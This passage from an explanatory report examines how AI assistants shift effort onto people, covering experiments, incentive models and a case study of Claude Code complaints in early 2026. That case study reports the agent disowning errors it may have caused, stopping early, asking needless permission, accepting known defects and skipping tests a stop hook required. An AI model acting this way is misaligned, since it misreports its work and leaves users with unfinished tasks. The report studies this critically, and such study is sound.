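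Everyone saw 320 images in four blocks, with 24 defects in each block. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks and missed five in the last. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2. This is fairly weak evidence, because the study had 42 people and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test.

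The two groups spent about the same time searching, and both uncovered roughly 90% of each board. Both said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, measuring human work only in minutes would have missed the change.

The students with the robot had some reason to relax, because there was nothing for them to find in the first three blocks, which took about an hour. Unlike the recruiters, they still improved on the machine's result. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and the students found 3.3 more, so together they caught about 98%, compared with about 80% for students working alone.

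A later study, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), paired people with other people on a task resembling reading mammograms. Second inspectors searched for significantly less time when they could see the first inspector's marks, but showed no sign of loafing when the marks were hidden. Both kinds of team found more targets than people working alone, so the reduced effort did not cancel the benefit of a second look.

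People also reduce their checking on purpose. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described checking AI output less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when they trusted the system. One resumed checking after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". Checking less can be a sensible use of time, as long as the person judges the stakes and the AI's reliability correctly.

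### Paying people to pay attention

An organisation can also leave the AI as good as possible and pay people to check it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Suppose a worker who puts in effort $e$, at a personal cost of $e^2/2$, catches a share $e$ of the AI's errors and earns $R$ for every correct result. If the AI is wrong with probability $p$, the worker's best effort is

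$$e = Rp.$$

To get the worker to catch half the errors, the organisation has to pay 5 per correct result when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The paper proves that under any rule that depends only on accuracy, the payment must grow without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, organisations may respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, accepting its occasional failures or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

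*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes planting errors instead. If the organisation makes the AI wrong on 10% of tasks and pays a bonus of 5 for each planted error the worker corrects, the worker's optimal effort is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, however good the AI is otherwise. The bonus averages only 0.25 per task. Airports similarly insert fake threat images into baggage scans. The paper's tests assume that workers respond as the model predicts, so they don't show how real workers would react to being deliberately misled.

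In Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, the firm wants more human effort per project for a different reason, which is that it pays for the AI. A worker has a fixed number of hours and wants to complete as many successful projects as possible. If setting up a project takes $t_0$ hours and checking it takes $t$, the worker and the firm maximise

$$\text{worker: } \frac{P(t)}{t+t_0}, \qquad \text{firm: } \frac{P(t)-k}{t+t_0},$$

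where $P(t)$ is the project's chance of success and $k$ is what the AI costs per project, measured in successful projects. Because each new project costs the firm $k$ and the worker nothing extra, the firm prefers fewer projects and more checking.

In this example, the working week is 40 hours, each project takes one hour to set up, and the AI succeeds 26% of the time. An hour of checking fixes 63% of its failures, and the AI costs 0.2 per project.

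| Who chooses the checking time | Minutes of checking | Projects | Successes | Successes minus AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 41 | 23.7 | 14.9 | 10.1 |
| Firm | 62 | 19.7 | 14.5 | 10.6 |

The firm wants about 50% more checking on each project, but the working week stays at 40 hours, so more effort per project doesn't mean more hours overall. The model doesn't account for whether an hour of checking is more tiring than an hour of starting new projects.

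Qi and Wang also find that workers who overestimate the AI check too little, and that a more capable AI can then reduce the number of successes. Workers who underestimate it check more than is best for their own results, but this can bring the amount of checking closer to what the firm wants, so the firm may profit from leaving their mistake uncorrected. Making workers bear part of the AI's cost also increases checking and can raise the firm's profit.

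### A bonus where human effort pays

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested payments on real people. They start from a rule for when a self-interested person accepts an AI's answer without working out their own:

$$P_{\text{AI}} \ge P_{\text{human}} - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

The two probabilities are the chances of being right, $\lambda$ is the cost of the person's effort, $\gamma$ is the reward for a right answer and $\beta$ is the penalty for a wrong one. If a right answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty and the effort feels like losing a penny, the person will accept the AI's answer even when their own would be up to 17 percentage points more likely to be right.

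In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they could accept the AI's answer or classify it themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had classified the photograph themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had classified it themselves and the AI's confidence was low. The maximum earnings were the same in all three groups.

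| Payment | Images completed | AI answers accepted | Accuracy | Accuracy where people beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 25.4 | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every image | 26.9 | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 23.6 | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point overall and by more than seven points on the images where people had an advantage. The bonus on every image lowered accuracy, partly because people could earn it without doing the work. People in that group often chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer, and some said they did it for the money.

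People offered the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load and completed fewer images. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of images completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. The extra effort therefore improved individual answers but probably reduced the number of correct answers in five minutes. That may be worthwhile for medical scans but not for sorting holiday photographs.

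### Who knows, who agrees and who pays

In these cases, the designers want the person to work harder because the work improves the result. The software agents that Sun and colleagues trained without an effort penalty also took more of the user's time, but their designers did not intend this. The reward left that time out.

Shifting work to people deliberately isn't necessarily fair. In the model from Athey and colleagues, the organisation chooses the AI on purpose, but its payoff doesn't account for the employee's effort. Whether the employee knows about the arrangement, can refuse it and receives anything for the extra work are separate questions.

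| Case | What the person knows | Payment for the extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters with the weaker aid | The aid's accuracy | Hourly rate and accuracy bonus, the same as with the better aid |
| Less reliable AI in Athey and colleagues | The AI's reliability | None in the model |
| Planted errors | How often they occur and what catching one pays | A bonus for each one caught |
| Targeted bonus | Which images carry it | A bonus, offset by a lower basic rate |

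The recruiters knew how accurate their aid was, but they weren't told in their instructions that other recruiters had a better one. The job was advertised as screening applicants for a consultancy's client, with no mention of an experiment. They had agreed to review applications, not to use a weaker tool that would keep them alert. Athey and colleagues avoid the question of consent by assuming that the employee stays whatever the organisation chooses.

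Planted errors and targeted bonuses are better in this respect, because both depend on people knowing the rules. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* calls for fair wages, transparent policies and respect for workers' autonomy. Holstein and colleagues also want workers to help decide how to trade accuracy against mental load and pay. Their own targeted bonus shows why, since it required more effort without raising the maximum anyone could earn.

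There is a good case for keeping people engaged even when it takes more of their time. The circuit-board inspectors caught defects that the robot missed, and people may lose this ability if they stop practising. In a reading experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked through problems with or without an AI, then all continued without one. Those who had used the AI solved 76% of the final three problems and skipped more of them than the others, who solved 89%. The test came right after the AI was removed, so it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill, but it suggests that someone who has been relying on an AI is poorly prepared to take over from it at short notice.

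These benefits can justify paying for extra human effort, but an organisation should still count that effort. An organisation that wants to preserve skill can have people decide some cases without AI, in paid time, and give them the best available aid for the rest. It would then know how many hours the practice takes. If it deliberately weakened the aid instead, the extra 11 seconds recruiters spent on each application would be much easier to overlook.

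## Claude Code in early 2026: unfinished work returned to users

Outside experiments, hardly anyone records how much work an assistant leaves to its users, so complaints are usually the first sign of a change. In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy". It would write part of a program and leave a comment telling them to fill in the rest. OpenAI replied that December that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that the change wasn't intentional. In January 2024, it released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo meant to leave fewer tasks incomplete. OpenAI didn't give a cause for the problem in the announcement, and the complaints alone weren't enough to measure how much extra work people had been doing.

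Similar complaints arose in 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on a developer's computer and can read, write and run code by itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that many heavy users had found it taking shortcuts, ignoring instructions and making more mistakes. The most widely shared evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who in April posted an analysis of 6,852 coding sessions.

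The sessions ran from 30 January to 1 April and included 234,760 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a test. Laurenzo concluded that the agent used to research a change before making it but had begun to edit first.

| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files it hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

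The first two rows describe the agent's habits, which matter to the user only if less reading leads to worse edits, for example when the agent inserts new code between a function and the comment that explains it. The interruption rate is closer to a measure of human work, because a developer who interrupts usefully has to stop what they are doing, read the agent's output, find the mistake and write a correction. The rate reached 11.4 in the last days of the records. But it also depends on how closely people watch, and a developer who has stopped trusting an agent will watch it more closely.

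### A script that refused to let the agent stop

The best-known figure in the analysis is a count of 173 alerts in 17 days, about ten a day, after none before 8 March. The alerts came from a script that ran whenever the agent was about to end its turn. The script searched the agent's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "good stopping point". If it found one, it blocked the stop and sent back an instruction to keep working. It did this only once per turn, to avoid trapping the agent in a loop.

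| Category | Alerts | Typical phrase | What the user would otherwise have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disowned errors | 73 | "not caused by my changes" | Trace the error and get it fixed |
| Requests for permission | 40 | "should I continue?" | Come back and say yes |
| Early stopping | 18 | "natural checkpoint" | Work out what is missing and restart the agent |
| Accepted defects | 14 | "known limitation" | Live with the defect or ask again |
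| Session too long | 4 | "continue in a new session" | Start again and re-explain the task |

All five categories can put work on the user, but the amounts differ greatly. A request for permission takes a second to answer, but the wait for that answer can be much longer because these developers left agents running for half an hour or more. If someone checks on an agent every 30 minutes, one that stops to ask whether it should continue will sit idle for about 15 minutes on average. A penalty on conversation length, like CollabLLM's, would barely reflect this delay.

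A disowned error can take the user much longer. They have to check whether the error was already there, then fix it or send the agent back. Sometimes the agent is right and its message is useful, but the script didn't allow for this. It replied that nothing was pre-existing because all the tests had passed before the agent started. That may have been a reasonable rule for these projects, but one developer who replied to Anthropic online had seen Claude correctly identify older errors in their own projects.

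The script also matched phrases regardless of context. "I fixed an existing bug" and "this function is getting long" would both trigger it, so some of the 173 alerts may have been false alarms.

The count of zero before 8 March is weaker evidence than it looks. The script's author added each phrase after a specific incident, so the script couldn't have caught anything before those incidents, and the analysis doesn't include the date the script was installed. The behaviour also occurred before 8 March, since the same analysis lists six earlier occasions when the user had to correct the agent for disowning an error. It lists 13 afterwards, which is a much smaller increase than from zero to ten a day.

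The totals also differ: the five categories add up to 149 alerts, while the daily counts add up to 176. A quarter of the alerts came on 18 March.

The script also took over some of the user's work by telling the agent to continue. The alerts are best read as the agent's attempts to hand work back, many of which never reached a person.

### Whose records, and who analysed them

The records seem to come from a single developer. A version of the analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, was posted under the account benvanik (2026). It covers four projects and includes a note that Claude produced it from the developer's own data. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on the team had similar experiences, but those were anecdotes.

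Using Claude to analyse the sessions makes the interpretation less reliable, but it doesn't make the counts wrong, since anyone with the files could repeat them. The text ends with a plea the model wrote for the return of its "ability to think". A model has no special access to how much computation it used in a past session, and this one was writing for a user who already believed that Anthropic had reduced it.

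The developer's way of working changed during the same weeks. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March, this grew to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects. The percentages in the analysis imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the 16 days from 8 March. Some of the decline could come from comparing a small amount of closely supervised work with a large amount of loosely supervised work.

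The claim that the agent made 80 times as many requests to Anthropic's servers in March as in February is even less reliable. The analysis lists 1,498 requests but 5,608 user prompts for February. A prompt normally leads to at least one request, so most of February's requests must be missing from the count.

The number of prompts hardly changed, at 5,701 in March. The analysis presents this as the human putting in the same effort for worse results. If that is right, it fits the definition of effort shifting, because each finished piece of work would have required more from the person. But there is no March count of finished work to compare with the 191,000 lines the developer merged in one weekend during the good period. The closest evidence is that the word "commit", which developers use for saving a finished change, became 58% less common in the prompts.

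Other users, in a Hacker News discussion titled *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, disagreed about whether anything had changed. Many described the same decline, but several who broke their work into small, reviewed steps had noticed none, and one pointed to an independent tracker that showed no problem. Another suggested that dozens of agents adding code at that speed had left a codebase too tangled for any agent to work on. These are individual impressions, but the last is a serious alternative explanation that the records can't rule out.

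### What Anthropic found

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much reasoning the model writes out before it acts. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster on most tasks. Users could change the setting, but most kept the default. Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on 7 April.

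The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that they would resume faster. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. The agent could still see what it had done but lost more and more of the record of why. This made it forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

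Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final reply. It had tested the instruction for weeks without finding a problem. When it later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

None of these changes involved training. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, concluded that the models themselves weren't to blame.

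The change in default effort resembles the objectives that count some people's effort and omit others'. Anthropic weighed the quality of results against waiting time and computing, both of which matter to users, but didn't mention the time people spend on corrections when it described the decision. As a hypothetical example, suppose medium effort saves two minutes of waiting per task. If it makes a simple task fail 2 percentage points more often, and each failure takes ten minutes to repair, the user saves two minutes and loses an average of 0.2. If it makes a long engineering task fail 10 percentage points more often, and each failure takes an hour to repair, the user saves two minutes and loses an average of six. Medium effort could therefore have been better for most tasks but worse for Laurenzo's team.

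### The dates don't match

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the three causes Anthropic gave. The timing matches much less well. The table also lists one earlier change that Anthropic's April account omits.

| Change | In force | The developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides how long to reason | From 9 February | 5.2 files read per edit that week, 2.8 the next |
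| Medium effort by default | 4 March–7 April | 2.5 that week, 2.2 the next; alerts from 8 to 25 March |
| Bug that deleted reasoning | 26 March–10 April | 2.0 that week, 1.6 the next; no alert counts |
| Limit on text length | 16–20 April | None, as the records end on 1 April |

After the first few days, the biggest weekly fall in reading came in mid-February, more than two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The alert counts end on 25 March, the day before the bug appeared, and the length limit came three weeks after the bug. So of the three changes, only the lower default effort could have contributed to the alerts.

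Even that is doubtful, because the analysis's author said in the Hacker News discussion that the problems had continued for a month with effort at its maximum. A change to the default wouldn't have affected someone who had already changed the setting. Unless the author raised it only partway through, Anthropic's account explains almost none of the alerts.

The April account also doesn't mention early stopping or needless requests for permission. It explains forgetfulness, repetition and a general loss of quality, which surely made work for users. It may well be right about most of the people who complained, since most of them used the default settings.

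The earlier change may well explain the mid-February fall. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote in reply to Laurenzo that "adaptive thinking", in which the model sets how much it reasons at each turn, had become the default on 9 February with the new Opus 4.6 model. Cherny later examined five sessions from another user, all at high effort, and found that the turns with invented facts contained no reasoning, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One user in the forum discussion found that doing this and raising the effort level restored the old performance, but the user whose sessions Cherny had read still got poor results. Laurenzo also had it switched off, at least by the end.

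Laurenzo instead blamed a change that hid the model's reasoning from users, which Anthropic rolled out between 5 and 12 March. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display, and that a model reading the saved sessions might mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. In the analysis, Laurenzo tried to avoid this mistake by estimating the length of hidden reasoning from a coded signature attached to it. By that estimate, the typical length had already fallen by about two thirds in late February, when users could still see the reasoning, so hiding it can't have caused the fall.

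The author also suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to meet demand, according to Nolan. The analysis gives the theory little support, because after 8 March estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter outside working hours than during them.

People who used the same model through other software also complained. In *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, Jaeger, a user of the code editor Cursor, reported that often only 20% of the requested work got done. According to a reply in that thread, Cursor's default effort was high, so Anthropic's switch to medium wouldn't explain this. After Opus 4.7 arrived, *Claude 4.7 is ignoring stop hooks* described an agent that repeatedly finished without running the tests a script had told it to run. Both are single reports, but they are a reason to doubt that the three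 fixes solved every problem.

### Later models and their instructions

An instruction that one model needs can be useless or harmful for the next, and by late 2026 Anthropic's advice to developers had become specific to each model. *Prompting best practices*, a guide that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, starts with how individual models behave differently and how to change their prompts. For its Claude 5 models, Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's standard instructions, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*.

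Some of the model's instructions may have encouraged the shortcuts. Users who examined Claude Code's standard prompt thought it pushed the model too hard towards simple solutions. One recalled that earlier Claude models had built far more than anyone asked for, so many people still kept their own instructions against it. A prompt written to stop one model from building too much could easily make its successor do too little.

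Telling an agent to do more doesn't always work. The project's instruction file required the agent to fix every failure, and the script's replies cited this rule, but the agent still triggered 73 alerts for disowning errors.

Opus 4.6 also asked many irrelevant questions in the tests by Trinh and colleagues, so its needless requests for permission may reflect poor judgement about when to involve a person.

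### Little to learn about training

This case is good evidence that an agent can start leaving more work to people without any new training. Anthropic changed a default, introduced a bug and added two short limits to a prompt, and users had to deal with the results. Researchers who compared people's workload in February and April without knowing about these changes might have attributed the whole difference to training.

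Training may still be partly to blame. The developer's good period began on 30 January and includes the release of Opus 4.6 in early February, so part of the comparison may be between two differently trained models. One user in the exchange with Cherny thought Opus understood problems but avoided them, and guessed that this was because human feedback in training had rewarded finishing quickly. Neither Anthropic's account nor the analysis describes what the training reward counted, whether it penalised long reasoning, or whether it gave full credit for tasks that a person had to rescue. If it did both of these last two things, the agent would have been penalised for effort and had a partner to fall back on, which are the conditions for free-riding.

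An agent might use phrases such as "should I continue?" because it does too little reasoning to tell whether the task is finished, because it is following a prompt to keep replies short, or because training rewarded handing work back. The phrases alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations more easily than its users can. It could give Opus 4.6 and its predecessor the same unfinished tasks, with the same prompt and effort setting, and count how often a person has to tell each one to continue. A difference would suggest that the cause lies in the models, and so in their training. To test the reward itself, Anthropic would have to train two copies of one model in the same way, except that only one copy's score would drop each time a person has to tell the model to continue.

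## Measured human effort in work with AI agents

The developer who documented Claude Code's decline in early 2026 counted interruptions but not working hours. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had timed developers in a 2025 randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to ignore the AI.

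The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. People can therefore think an agent is saving them work when it is adding to it.

The raw averages differed by more, 34%, because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with each developer's own forecast, made before the coin flip, of how long the task would take without AI:

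$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

$T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, $\hat{T}_i$ is the forecast, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient $\beta$ compares tasks with and without AI access that developers expected to take equally long. A value of 0.174 means that tasks with AI access took 19% more time, because $e^{0.174}$ is about 1.19.

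### Where the extra minutes went

The developers recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of video by hand with what the developers were doing at each moment. When developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen.

Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 4% waiting. On a task that would have taken an hour without AI and took 71 minutes with it, that would be about six minutes of reviewing and cleanup and three of waiting. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent some of the reviewing time on code they threw away.

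The trial measured time, which is a poor guide to strain. A minute of waiting counted the same as a minute of debugging, although one developer spent the waiting time on Twitter. One developer said that working with AI felt like less effort, while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. The AI may have made the work both longer and more pleasant.

The finished code was of similar quality with and without AI, so the developers using AI spent more time on much the same result. But the study compared working with AI to working without it, so it doesn't show how the AI's training reward affected that time. The most likely causes of the slowdown included the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the projects' size, which averaged more than a million lines of code. A model trained with a penalty on the user's time would have had the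 same difficulties, although it might have wasted less of that time on bad suggestions.

### The same trial with newer tools

By late 2025, AI was probably saving developers time, although METR considers its newer data unreliable. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. Many of the developers used agents such as Claude Code. METR (2026) published its estimates in February.

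| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

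Leaving out even a few tasks that AI greatly speeds up can hide most of the time it saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. Together, the ten tasks take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the measured saving is zero.

An outside reanalysis gives some support to this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI made tasks 6% faster overall and 12% faster where developers had expected it to save a lot of time, which are the tasks they had most reason to withhold.

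Agents have also made human time harder to define. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. If someone gives an agent instructions for five minutes, leaves it running for an hour and reviews the result for five minutes, the task took 70 minutes by the clock but only ten minutes of human work. The gap between the two measures mattered little in the first trial, where people spent 4% of their time waiting, but it matters much more when agents run for an hour without help.

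More recent estimates are based on output instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher at the company gets done. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it. In the first trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they had AI, a difference that could be due to chance, yet they took longer to finish. Even if Kwa is right, a rise in output doesn't show whether the researchers are putting in more effort or less.

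Neither METR's second trial nor Kwa's estimate compares models with different training rewards, so they can't show why a tool saves more time. Its developer may have begun to count the user's effort in the training reward, or the tool may have become better at programming.

### Making advertisements with a person or an AI

METR's trials compared tasks that developers did with and without AI. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) compared AI partners with human ones. Its 2,234 participants spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's annual report, each paired at random with another person or an AI agent. Partners shared a chat window and a workspace where both could write text, choose pictures and generate new ones. The agent could do everything a person could except submit the finished ad. Nobody told participants what kind of partner they had, but nearly 95% of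 those with an AI partner recognised it as one.

The platform logged every message and edit, so this experiment measured human actions directly. The table gives approximate averages per person, calculated from the published totals and differences.

| Per person | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 22 | 35 |
| Edits to the text | 1,410 | 380 |
| Share of the text written by the partner | 50% | 58% |
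| Ads submitted | 3.8 | 5.8 |

People with an AI partner wrote less of the advertisement and gave more instructions. They made 73% fewer edits but sent 56% more messages. An edit is a single change made while typing, so typing the extra messages offset part of the reduction in edits. If the average message were 50 characters long (a figure assumed for illustration), the 13 extra messages would take about 650 keystrokes, well over half of the roughly 1,000 edits avoided.

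Everyone worked for 40 minutes, so the time saved appears only as more ads per person. An ad took about seven minutes of human time with an AI partner and about ten with a human one. A human pair still made more ads in total, between seven and eight, because two people were working. Ju and Aral's experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much work the AI saved compared with having no partner.

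The extra ads were of mixed quality. Independent raters scored the text from human-AI teams 0.32 points higher on a 7-point scale and the images 0.14 points lower. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. The ads from human-AI teams were more similar to one another.

People shifted work to the agent here, and they had a motive to do so, since typing takes effort and an AI partner doesn't resent an unfair share. Ju and Aral suggest that norms of fairness and reciprocity stop people from shifting work onto a human partner in the same way. People also handed over more once they were satisfied with the agent. Its share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points around the moments when they praised its work, while praise for a human partner had no significant effect.

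The 58% is a little less certain than the other figures. The software credited the agent with any change that added more than ten characters at once, so a sentence that a participant pasted in would have counted as the agent's.

Every participant worked with the same version of GPT-4o, which had the same instructions and received a prompt every ten seconds to act or wait. Its tendency to write could have come from its training, those instructions or the regular prompting. To find out which, Ju and Aral would have needed a second agent that differed only in its training.

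### An AI that assigns the work

An agent can also leave work to people openly, by asking them to do it. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, built a system in which GPT-4o runs the project and divides it into steps. It calls on the person, much as an agent calls a search engine, when a step needs their judgement, creativity, private knowledge or permission. They compared this system with the usual arrangement, in which the person runs the project and calls on the AI.

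Sixteen people planned trips within a budget, and another 16 outlined stories. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks, one under each arrangement, and rated the mental effort afterwards.

| | Person leads | AI leads |
|---|---|---|
| Story writing: reported mental effort | 87.9 | 70.6 |
| Story writing: quality, scored by a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| Travel planning: accuracy | 72.7% | 86.7% |

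Writers found the work easier when the AI assigned it, and their stories were better. Human raters also preferred these stories. Reported effort also fell in travel planning, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Counting the agent's requests as work shifted to the human would have led to the opposite conclusion, because that count misses the work people do when an agent asks for nothing. In interviews, participants said that under the ordinary arrangement they wrote prompt after prompt and checked what came back, which one of them called a "management burden". Choosing between two plot twists when asked may be less tiring than working out what to ask for next.

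The study measured effort as the strain participants reported. Both sessions had the same time limit, so the study can't show whether people would have finished sooner in one than in the other. The effort ratings also leave out a questionnaire that participants filled in the day before about their skills, knowledge and preferences, which the AI-led system used to decide when to involve them. Tang and colleagues say they report only significant results, apart from the travel-planning effort score, so measures on which the AI-led system did no better may be missing.

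It is unclear whether the assignments themselves made the work easier, because the AI-led system also guided people step by step, encouraged them and used a friendly tone, any of which could lower effort ratings. Some participants felt "carried along" by the guidance. That could be a drawback for people who want a meaningful share of the work, as many players did in the target-catching game.

Both arrangements used GPT-4o with the same settings, so the difference in strain came from the instructions and software around the model. The study doesn't show how a model trained to assign work would behave, but it does show that penalizing an assistant during training for every request to the user could make it more tiring to work with, if people then had to manage the project themselves.

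### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Software logs record how people work with agents in everyday use, though nobody assigns these people to conditions or asks them to rate their effort. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

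A higher interruption rate doesn't mean that experienced users worked harder. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. New users let it proceed without approval in only about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over 100 turns of five actions each, a user who approves every action and interrupts five times intervenes 505 times, while one who approves nothing and interrupts nine times intervenes nine times. An approval is usually quicker than a correction, but counting only interruptions leaves out 500 of the first user's 505 interventions.

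People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Another 14% had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, which is little evidence that the agent had left them with unwanted work.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and next most often to get diagnostic information or test results (21%). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. Claude itself classified the sessions and the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

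*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In these data, which run to September 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. In Anthropic's own data, by contrast, the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

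Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of questions surprising. The two studies cover different groups of users, since people who publish their coding sessions are early adopters working on open-source projects. The studies may also define questions differently, because Anthropic's list of stops includes requests for passwords and approval.

In the SWE-chat data, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it finished its turn on about 46% of prompts. Yet a language model scored 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for overall success, so success scores alone don't show how often users corrected the agent. How much effort this took is unclear, because such a reply can be three words or a page, and many of these users were what Baumann and colleagues call "expert nitpickers", who knew exactly what they wanted.

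The logs also omit work outside the conversation, and Baumann and colleagues note that their timings don't include the coding people do before or after a session. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the saved version of a project. Developers deleted much of the rest, and reading code closely enough to reject it takes time.

The most encouraging trend is among Anthropic's own staff, who went from stepping in 5.4 times per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. By this count, that is the opposite of effort shifting. But the company's models, its software and its employees' habits could all have changed over those months, and each could have reduced the need to step in.

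Users affect how much an agent does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that people made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. A change in who uses an agent can therefore change the average amount of work it leaves to people, even if the model stays the same. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

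Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. Such training should lead Claude to ask questions more often on complex tasks. But a model without that training might also ask more when a task is harder, and the usage data include no such model for comparison.
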